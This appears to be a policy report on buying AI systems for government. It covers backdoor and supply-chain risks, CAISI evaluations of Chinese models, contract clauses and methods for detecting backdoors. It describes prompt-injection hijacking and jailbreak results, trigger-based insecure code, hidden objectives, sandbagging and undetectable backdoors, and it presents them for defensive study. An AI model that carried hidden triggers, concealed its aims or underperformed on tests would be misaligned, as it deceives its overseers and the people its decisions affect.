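The case for excluding Chinese models rests mainly on their developers' opportunity to install a backdoor. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a developer in Beijing would find it hard to refuse a request for one. The developer is also best placed to install it, because it controls the whole of training, and the buyer has no reliable way of finding it afterwards. This may be enough reason to exclude Chinese models from a weapons system.

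None of this shows that Chinese models are compromised more often, and nobody knows how often models from each country are tampered with. A model's country of origin also describes only one link in its supply chain. In the hypothetical coding agent case, Chinese intelligence officers compromised an American model by poisoning public code, and a ban on Chinese suppliers would not have slowed them.

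CAISI, the federal AI testing body, has evaluated several leading Chinese models since 2025.

| Model and publication date | What CAISI tested | Main results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | 19 benchmarks covering ability, security and political narratives, alongside four US models | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow planted malicious instructions |
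| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Eight ability benchmarks, plus censorship in four languages | Modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and heavily censored in Chinese |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Nine ability benchmarks in five fields, plus cost | About eight months behind leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Ability, resistance to planted instructions, and refusal of dangerous requests | Public attacks never hijacked it, but it refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks |
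| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK AI Security Institute) | Writing software exploits and attacking a simulated company network | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in the network attack, against 28.5 for the best US models |

None of these evaluations reports a test for backdoors. Most of the benchmarks measure how good a model is at coding, science, mathematics or hacking. Those results help officials judge the competition with China and decide whether a model would do the job, but a compromised model could score just as well.

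The hijacking tests come closest to the agency's problem. Hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, means planting instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys an outsider instead of its user. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulation. DeepSeek's R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the findings showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

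GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, fits that conclusion less well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a test of the model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers planted instructions for four malicious tasks, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against each model. No attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, but only for one task and with the instructions hidden in one place. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, which were also Chinese, but not for as long as the closed US models.

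CAISI tested the US models with their developers' extra safeguards and the Chinese models without any. An agency would receive the products that way, but an integrator could add its own safeguards, so some of the gap may be due to the safeguards rather than the origin of the weights. CAISI also ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online service might give different results.

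A rule that excludes suppliers by country would treat DeepSeek's R1-0528 and GLM-5.2 alike, although R1-0528 was easy to hijack and GLM-5.2 was not. An agency that cares about hijacking can measure it directly. GLM-5.2's good result is no evidence that its weights are free of backdoors, because a model can resist an outsider's instructions and still obey its developer's trigger. Nor does R1-0528's bad result suggest sabotage, since weak training would explain it.

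Country of origin is a better guide to political bias. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. This bias is real and probably deliberate, though hardly secret. It would matter in a translation service but very little in a system that sorts benefit claims.

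Excluding Chinese models also has a drawback for verification. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. An agency that rules it out must accept a weaker open-weight model or buy a closed service whose weights it cannot examine. A ban can still be the right choice for a defence system, because a backdoor could do severe harm and alternatives exist. The agency should record the ban in its threat model as a judgement about who might want to attack, and keep its checks on the remaining suppliers.

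### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The nearest thing to public evidence of a trigger in a Chinese model is a November 2025 report by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, even if they were irrelevant to the task. The company ran its own copy of the downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have caused the difference.

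R1 produced vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt made no such mention. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, although this looks like a backdoor because a few words in the input make the code worse. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to comply had taught it a negative association with certain words, which also affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. Extra details in a prompt can also make a model perform worse, whether or not they are political. CrowdStrike also tried many phrases, so the largest increase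 it found is probably somewhat inflated by luck.

Sabotage would be an odd explanation for these triggers, because a saboteur targeting the US government would more likely pick something common in federal code, as the attackers did in the hypothetical case. The modest effect doesn't rule sabotage out, though, because a careful attacker would want the flaws to look like ordinary mistakes.

A buyer may never learn which explanation is right, but for some purposes it doesn't need to. A State Department office that builds websites for Tibetan exile groups has good reason to avoid R1 even if nobody meant any harm. The benefits agency would seldom use the words that seem to cause the problem, so the finding is much weaker evidence about the danger of choosing a DeepSeek model for ClaimSort.

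## What to require in the contract

After an agency chooses a supplier, what it can check depends largely on the contract. Suppose the benefits agency wants to confirm every night that ClaimSort is still running the approved weights. Integrator A hosts the system, so it must either run the comparison itself or give the agency access. It may have innocent reasons to refuse, such as staff time or the privacy of its other customers. Unless the contract obliges Integrator A to cooperate, the agency has to take its word that nobody has replaced the model. The agency can ask for the right to check later, but Integrator A will have less reason to agree once it no longer faces rival bidders.

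The terms below answer the main threats to ClaimSort.

| Contract term | Threat it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Name every model, dataset and supplier, and report any change | A banned or compromised component hidden behind Integrator A's name |
| Let the agency run its own tests on the system in use | Harmful behaviour that appears only after compression |
| Supply a checksum of the approved weights and allow regular comparisons | Replaced weights |
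| Give notice of every update, with time to test it | A poisoned update |
| Report break-ins at any company that can change a component | Replaced weights or data-stealing code |
| Keep old versions, fine-tuning examples and logs | An attack that comes to light months later |
| Impose the same duties on subcontractors | Bias or a fraud backdoor planted at Subcontractor C |
| Let the agency suspend the system at once | Further harm during an investigation |
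| Export the agency's data and help it move to another supplier | Dependence on a system the agency no longer trusts |

The agency also has to be ready to use these rights. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post for private buyers, Zava (2026) points out that time to evaluate a new model is of little use to a buyer with no tests to run.

### The budget office's minimum

Two OMB memos from April 2025 set minimum requirements for federal agencies, except for national security systems. M-25-22, the one on buying AI, requires contract terms that let the agency test and monitor a system throughout the contract. The vendor must give notice before it adds new AI features or components. The contract must also protect the agency from dependence on one vendor and bar the vendor from training commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent.

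M-25-21, on using AI, adds duties for high-impact uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. ClaimSort would probably count as high-impact, because its choice of queue can decide whether someone waits weeks for money. If the agency cannot get the source code, the model or the data, M-25-21 requires it to test in other ways, such as sending queries and studying the answers.

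That rule stops a supplier from using secrecy as an excuse to avoid all testing. But it lets an agency comply without examining any model weights, and neither memo specifically requires a search for backdoors. An agency that wants more than black-box access has to negotiate for it.

### GSA's clause in three versions

GSA runs contracts that the whole government can buy through, so its standard terms affect many purchases. In 2026 it wrote an AI clause, 552.239-7001. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all kinds of AI. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower proposal for comment in June, titled *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*.

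After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation" from its regulations. This makes it policy until GSA withdraws it or finishes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

| | March draft | June proposal | Autumn clause |
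| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | AI of every kind | Large language models (LLMs) that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" their use of US-controlled LLMs | Foreign-control rules remain, with an exception for fully open models |
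| Other suppliers | The contractor answers for them | Separate flow-down terms for four roles, or attestations | Flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Right kept | Right kept; the contractor makes best efforts to supply the tools |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within seven days of identifying it | Same | Same |
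| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Liability for the cost of removing a system | No cap | A cap for the contracting officer to fill in | At most 25% of the affected order |

The autumn clause's move to LLMs left out some systems that an attacker might well target, such as a malware detector or an image-recognition model that is not built on an LLM. ClaimSort should still be covered, since it is a fine-tuned language model that reads claimants' files. The clause also expressly covers document and productivity tools, which the June exceptions might have exempted.

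When the clause applies, it overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, including click-through licences, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The government's right to run benchmark tests would presumably override a click-through licence that forbade them.

### Foreign control and open models

The March ban on foreign AI covered any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. Kramarczyk and Robbins note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that it covered even open-source data and research. Few integrators could have complied, because volunteers all over the world maintain common software libraries.

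The June version instead set criteria, listed in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). A US company subject to US law should develop, manage and operate the model. No foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model's integrity or security. Companies under the direction or control of an adversary government may not develop or operate the core components. Incidental foreign parts, such as open-source libraries, are acceptable if they bring no security risk or foreign control.

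Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA also asked the public whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign control where changes to a model "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions". This wording fairly describes a compromised model, so GSA evidently had the threat in mind. But the criteria concern who owns and runs a company, and the American developer in the hypothetical coding agent case would have met them.

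Under the autumn clause, contractors need not pass the rules on origin and foreign control down the supply chain for fully open models or other open-source components. A fully open model is one whose developer publishes its architecture, code and datasets as well as its weights. The exception does not cover open-weight models, which come without their training code and data.

The distinction makes sense for verification because outsiders can search a public dataset for poisoned examples, or retrain a small model on part of it to see what happens. They can do neither with B-Base 2, whose developer withheld its data. Still, nobody may have checked the published data, and a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among billions. Most well-known downloadable models, including DeepSeek's, would count as open-weight anyway.

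It is unclear how much the missing exception will matter. Under the autumn definitions, a subcontractor is a company that supplies something for the contract and handles government data. A developer that posts its model's weights online and has no contact with the agency does not seem to be one. The contractor may then have nobody to pass the foreign-control rules to and would have to judge the model's origin itself.

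### What contractors objected to

Most contractors do not own the models they sell. As a result, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), they face standard terms that large model companies will not negotiate, and those companies do not sign attestations for individual customers. A contractor may not learn that a model has changed until the developer publishes release notes. The coalition, whose members sell commercial products to the government, wanted GSA to hold contractors responsible only for what they control.

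Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, went further and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the rule would shut out open models, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and never see its data, and so could not meet the duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports both objections. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable, and the software industry group BSA wanted GSA to drop the foreign restrictions on open-source components.

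GSA made substantial concessions. It removed the definitions of the four supplier roles and tied flow-down to the handling of government data. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, where the June version covered any known failure to comply. GSA also filled in the liability cap, which had been left blank, making it impossible for bidders to price the risk.

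The coalition also disputed the June version's rule on political bias, which required models to be truthful and neutral. It said no current model could guarantee this. The autumn clause asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. An agency looking for a planted bias would do better to name the groups or companies it wants the model to treat alike and state how much difference in treatment it will accept.

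The coalition suggested two ways to deal with model companies that will not negotiate. One was to accept their published security certificates in place of attestations. This would save paperwork, but a certificate describes how a company protects its computers and gives no assurance about what a model has learned. The other was for GSA to negotiate with the model companies itself and publish a list of those it had accepted. This seems better, because GSA bargains for the whole government, while a small integrator has hardly any leverage.

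The contractors are right that they cannot report changes nobody tells them about. But if Integrator A can't find out when its model changes, neither can the agency. That is a reason to prefer that the integrator hold a fixed copy of the weights, as it does with B-Base 2, rather than pass each request to a model company's service.

### Terms that could reveal tampering

Much of the clause protects only data. The March and June versions bar contractors from using government data to train models for other customers, limit which staff can see it, and require contractors to keep it separate from other customers' data. Agencies need these protections, but a contractor can comply with all of them for years while running a poisoned model.

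During the June consultation, Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted this principle. It is the right principle for confidentiality but works badly for integrity, because the people best placed to poison a model often never touch the buyer's data. In the ClaimSort example, the flow-down terms would cover Subcontractor C, which labelled real claims, but would not seem to cover Developer B, which trained the original model, or the volunteers who maintain the libraries.

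The incident reporting rule in the June version had the same gap. It gave contractors 72 hours to report an incident affecting companies that handle government data. The legal definition of an incident includes threats to integrity, so a break-in at Integrator A would count even if the intruder altered the weights and copied nothing. A break-in at Developer B probably would not count. The agency could close the gap by requiring Integrator A to report any compromise it learns of at a company whose components it uses.

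The right to test is the most useful term for finding tampering. It applies to the system as deployed and configured for government users, so the agency would be testing the compressed version of ClaimSort that sorts claims. Under the March draft, the agency did not have to show the supplier its benchmarks, which made it harder for anyone to train a model to pass them. The government may also assess "other factors" of its choosing besides bias, truthfulness and safety. An agency that plans to look for backdoors should say so in the contract, to avoid a later dispute about whether the clause allows it.

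The June version added that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, so the agency should negotiate separately if it wants to study the weights directly. A smaller but still useful request is a checksum for each approved version. Integrator A could supply these without giving up a trade secret, because a checksum reveals nothing about how a model works.

The seven-day notice is weak protection against tampering. It covers material changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less accurate, and the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. A dishonest contractor will not report its own backdoor, and an honest one that has received a poisoned update will see nothing to report, because a good backdoor does not affect ordinary performance. The June proposal also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added, replaced or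 materially changed a model. This kind of term works better against tampering because the contractor has to report the change whether or not it thinks the change is harmful.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must also make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side. According to Zava, the autumn clause sets a minimum period of 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency can run the same claims through both versions and investigate any that they send to different queues.

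If another company decides to retire the model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. On 30 September, for example, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude on 30 November. If a contractor had used all five days, the agency would still have had more than seven weeks, enough for a 30-day evaluation if the replacement was ready.

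The clause also helps establish whether bad behaviour comes from a model's weights or from text it has just read, a question raised by Pliny's jailbreaks. Where a system records this information, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system took, which model handled a request and what sources it retrieved. If ClaimSort began to consult outside documents and sent a claim to the wrong queue, an investigator could check those documents for planted instructions. The clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", so the summary would not reveal whether a model had hidden aims.

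Some of the data protections could destroy evidence. When a contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and all backups, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. If researchers found a backdoor in B-Base 2 a month later, nobody could examine the version of ClaimSort that the agency had used. Before the deletion, the agency should copy the weights, the fine-tuning examples and their checksums, or order the contractor to keep them securely.

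The March and June versions required contractors to keep logs for at least 90 days from a security incident. In the hypothetical case, the company took nine months to discover the poisoning. If the 90 days run from the attack instead of its discovery, the contractor could have deleted the logs six months before the discovery. The June version also called for contractor logs that do not capture government data. Those logs would not contain the phrase shared by a fraud gang's claims, so the agency has to store ClaimSort's inputs and decisions itself.

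If the agency suspects something is wrong, the autumn wording on suspension lets it stop using the model "at any time", whereas the earlier versions tied suspension to performance problems. A warning from an intelligence service would be enough, even if ClaimSort's accuracy had not dropped. The agency still needs clerks who can take over the sorting, or it will hesitate to suspend the model.

Getting money back is harder. With a 25% cap, the contractor on a $4 million order would owe at most $1 million toward the cost of removing the system, and only after the agency had ended the contract for cause. In the June version, the contractor was liable for this cost only if it failed to correct a breach of the bias and truthfulness rules. A contractor that unknowingly delivered a poisoned model might not have breached anything. The order should therefore treat certain acts as breaches in themselves,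 such as running weights that do not match the approved checksum or updating the model without notice.

### Defence rules that name tampering

Congress has dealt with tampering more directly in defence procurement. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which also contains the DeepSeek ban, has three sections on the security and assessment of AI.

| Section | What the Defense Department must do | Date in the act |
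| --- | --- | --- |
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI security, covering model tampering, malicious saved models and supply chain attacks, among other threats | Policy within 180 days (mid-June 2026); report to Congress by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI contractors and put it into the procurement rules | Update to Congress by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models and write a common method for doing so | Team by 1 June 2026; method by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |

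Section 1513 matters most for contracts. Its framework has to cover insider threats, data poisoning and deliberate tampering, with stricter security for the most capable systems. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and the technology it protects includes model weights and training data. A developer could therefore have duties because it made the model, even if it never received defence data, and GSA's clause has no real equivalent to this.

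The framework binds a contractor only once it is part of the procurement rules or the contract. Many purchases will also be made before Section 1533's assessment method is available. A programme manager who signs a five-year contract in 2026 could find in 2028 that the supplier has no duty to cooperate with the assessment. A short clause can prevent this by requiring the supplier to give assessors the access they need and to meet the new security rules within a set period, with an agreed way of pricing the extra work.

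### Model clauses in the EU and Australia

The EU's model clauses for public buyers start from the supplier's duties. A group of procurement specialists backed by the European Commission updated them in March 2025, and there is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such as payment and liability to the main contract.

The full version follows the EU's AI Act, which treats systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The act's article on cybersecurity calls, where appropriate, for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components such as B-Base 2. The clauses also require technical documentation and logging, and provide for audits of the supplier's compliance. ClaimSort's contract should provide for both audits and GSA's automated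 benchmarks. An audit can cover things the benchmarks cannot, such as who had access to the fine-tuning examples, but an agency can run the benchmarks every week without asking the supplier for anything new.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that buyers can choose from to suit their needs. The 2025 version covers both purchases of AI systems and sellers that use AI to deliver a service. Those sellers must tell the buyer, get approval and keep records of how they use the AI.

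GSA's autumn clause does not apply to a contractor's internal tools unless the agency receives or has access to them, or the contracting officer says otherwise. Yet a contractor could use a compromised coding agent to write software that the agency then buys. An American agency that buys custom software can follow the Australian approach and require the contractor to name its coding tools, ask before changing them and record which code the tools wrote.

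## Testing the model before acceptance and after each change

A contract can give the agency the right to test a model, but someone still has to choose the tests. The simplest take a computer a few minutes and show little more than where a file came from. The most demanding require the model's weights and specialists to study them. An agency can run the simple tests on everything it buys and reserve the demanding ones for systems that could do serious harm.

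| Check, from cheapest to dearest | Access needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checksum or signature | The file, and a checksum or key from a trusted source | Changes made after the supplier released the file | Anything already in the model |
| Safe file format and malware scan | The files | Runnable code and known malware | Learned behaviour and new ways of hiding code |
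| Behavioural tests | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Poor accuracy, broad bias and triggers that testers guess | Triggers that nobody guesses |
| Examination of weights and internal activity | The weights, specialists and sometimes a clean model for comparison | Some triggers that nobody guessed | Unfamiliar or deliberately disguised backdoors |

### Checksums, signatures and malware scans

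The agency should get the checksum by a different route from the file, because an attacker who replaced the file could also replace a checksum sent with it. A digital signature gives stronger protection. The supplier uses a secret key to turn the checksum into a signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. To pass off an altered file, the attacker would have to steal the secret key as well.

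A valid signature shows that the agency has the file Integrator A signed. Like a matching checksum, it doesn't show that the model is clean. On an approval form, "file matches the supplier's release" would be better wording than "signature verified", which is easy to misread as a finding about the model.

NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of the exact model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. The nightly check of ClaimSort's running weights needs such a record for comparison. The guidance also describes reproducible builds, in which a developer publishes a product's components and build instructions so that buyers can build it themselves and compare checksums. An agency will not retrain a large language model for this purpose, but it could repeat the compression step if Integrator A supplies the uncompressed weights and names its compression tool. The agency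 could then compare its result with Integrator A's, provided the tool gives the same output every time.

NCSC-NZ considers that safe file formats rarely have significant downsides, so the buying agency can refuse pickle files. Attackers can still scatter pieces of malware among the weights or in the accompanying metadata, where antivirus software may not look. Other code has to reassemble the pieces, which is a good reason to scan the loading scripts too and to open each new model first on an isolated computer. Specialised scanners for model files exist, but NCSC-NZ warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify.

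### Testing what the model does

Testers should start by running a few thousand past claims, whose correct queue the agency already knows, through the compressed version of ClaimSort that Integrator A will install. They can also write pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's age or region, which should expose a broad bias. Like CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models, these tests cannot rule out a backdoor.

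*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their average accuracy on four standard tests was within about 2.5 percentage points of that of clean models with otherwise identical training. Accuracy on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, differed by up to 10 points. An agency could look for such a difference only if it had a clean version of the model to compare.

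Searching for a trigger is much harder. Hughes and colleagues assumed that a tester would know which bad behaviour to look for, such as a safety filter passing dangerous requests, but not what triggered it. They inserted about 24,000 tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. This result overstates how well the method would work in practice, because they had included the trigger in the list of candidates.

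Each search also took about 3.6 million queries (24,000 × 150) to cover one-token triggers. The same tokens make 576 million two-token phrases, which would take about 86 billion queries to test.

Some models produced false leads. On one poisoned safety filter, 97% of random tokens changed a verdict of "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues regard a model whose verdicts change this easily as suspicious in itself. An agency has good reason to refuse such a model whether the cause is sabotage or poor training.

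If the system can take actions, testers have to record those as well as its replies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an AI agent misuse one of its tools while the user sees the usual reply, so a tester who read only the replies would pass the model.

### Audits for a hidden aim

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. Its researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system in its training would reward, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and an agency can seldom get the training data.

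*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which black-box access was also not enough to detect models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Investigators had 40 person-hours for five models even in the trial round, when the team hiding the behaviour made only a token effort.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 versions of one open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

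The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many openings of raw text, without chat formatting, for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models trained most thoroughly in concealment, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with conversation alone.

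This seems to conflict with Anthropic's exercise, where the team without the weights failed. But the best tools in the newer experiment required a way to send raw text or choose the opening words of the model's answer, which a chat window doesn't provide. A supplier that refuses to hand over its weights might still agree to this access, so it is worth asking for in the contract.

One of the 14 behaviours resembled a backdoor because the model gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this behaviour. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who worked at Anthropic. With this method, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained it into the model. Testers could similarly have ClaimSort write benefit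 claims and look for odd phrases that recur.

All 56 models had something to find, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The investigator was also a small model from 2025, and a newer one might do better.

Agencies also buy much simpler predictive models, for which query access may reveal more. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model with a calculator and query access audited clinical prediction networks from start to finish, so a vendor would not have needed to disclose its weights. But the auditor reported noise and accidental effects of training as readily as planted features, and a person would have to tell them apart.

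### Looking inside the model

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran the TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the programme's final results. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on clean and poisoned models that the teams had not seen.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computing power but did better as models grew.

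The table gives trigger-inversion results from some of the rounds. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.00 and guessing scores 0.50.

| Models tested | Date | Scores of different teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | August 2020 | 0.71, 0.88, 0.91 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | April 2021 | 0.79, 0.94 |
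| Android app classifiers | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00, 1.00 |

One winning detector's method helps explain the perfect scores on language models, which are hard to reconcile with Reese and colleagues' warning that such models are a "security crisis". The poisoned models had learned to produce a fixed sentence when the trigger appeared, so each word of that sentence strongly predicted the next. The detector tried every token as a possible first word and looked for a continuation to which the model assigned unusually high probability. It could therefore find the attacker's sentence without finding the trigger. A fraud backdoor in ClaimSort would produce only the name of a queue, so the detector would have no such sentence to find.

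The programme's evaluators tried the detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less reliably than the contest required. Four detectors that had scored 1.00 now gave very different results, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, the same kind of change had lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so weaker backdoors are not always harder to find. A fraud gang that submits 200 claims a year can still use a trigger that sometimes fails.

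False alarms were another persistent problem. Clean models can accidentally learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors may flag as planted triggers. Many detectors were also sensitive to training settings unrelated to poisoning. The programme did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so its results provide little evidence about the leading commercial models.

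Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a newer scanner that needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. A backdoored model tends to respond by leaking fragments of the examples used to poison it.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from the leaked text.
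3. It scores each phrase by how far the model concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and by how much less varied the output becomes. The result is a ranked list of possible triggers.

An incomplete phrase can still be useful, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The largest models had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about half the time.

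The scanner is less reliable when the backdoor's output varies, as it would for a coding agent that plants a different flaw in each program. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss other types of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Khilar (2026) describes a method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that suits products like ClaimSort, because it compares a fine-tuned model with the original. Khilar subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar also measures a few clean fine-tuned models to learn what is normal. In one case the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two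 small models.

The agency could use B-Base 2 as the original and ask Integrator A for some clean fine-tuned versions. This method would not reveal a backdoor that was already in B-Base 2, because both sets of weights would contain it and the subtraction would cancel it out.

Khilar also tested the method against an attacker by training models to keep their detection scores low. This defeated the method in all eight attempts, and the backdoors worked as well as before. An early version of the method also flagged two of six clean models whose training settings differed from those of the comparison set, though a correction removed those false alarms. Another scanner did worse on false alarms in an early test, rating five clean models "suspicious", according to *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

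Agencies cannot rely on cleaning a suspect model instead of testing it. NCSC-NZ suggests that pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, can reduce some kinds of poisoning. Hughes and colleagues found that removing half the attention heads, which are components of the network, cut the success rate of one kind of backdoor from about 21% to 10%. But with another kind, heavy pruning left the model doing no better than chance on general knowledge, while the backdoor became more active. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain of removing a backdoor completely, so an agency that confirms a backdoor should replace the model.

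### Backdoors that testing cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors. Its example is a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, guarantees approval. The company can then sell the right digits to applicants.

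In the simplest version, the company adds a hidden check to the model, which approves an application if those small details form a valid digital signature, like the one on a signed file. Only someone with the secret key can produce such a signature. The bank would have to forge one to find even a single input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original, so no amount of black-box testing will reveal the backdoor.

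A bank with access to the weights might notice the added check. For some simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure starts from.

These results need several assumptions:

- The attacker controls the training or can alter the finished model.
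- Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers widely believe this, and much of today's computer security relies on similar assumptions, but nobody has proved it.
- For the version that survives inspection of the weights, the network is of a particular kind, much simpler than a language model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) relaxed the last assumption. Its proof covers networks with many layers, but the first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and the others must satisfy a mathematical limit on how much they stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one. The paper also mentions an earlier design that extends to language models, but calls it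 far from practical.

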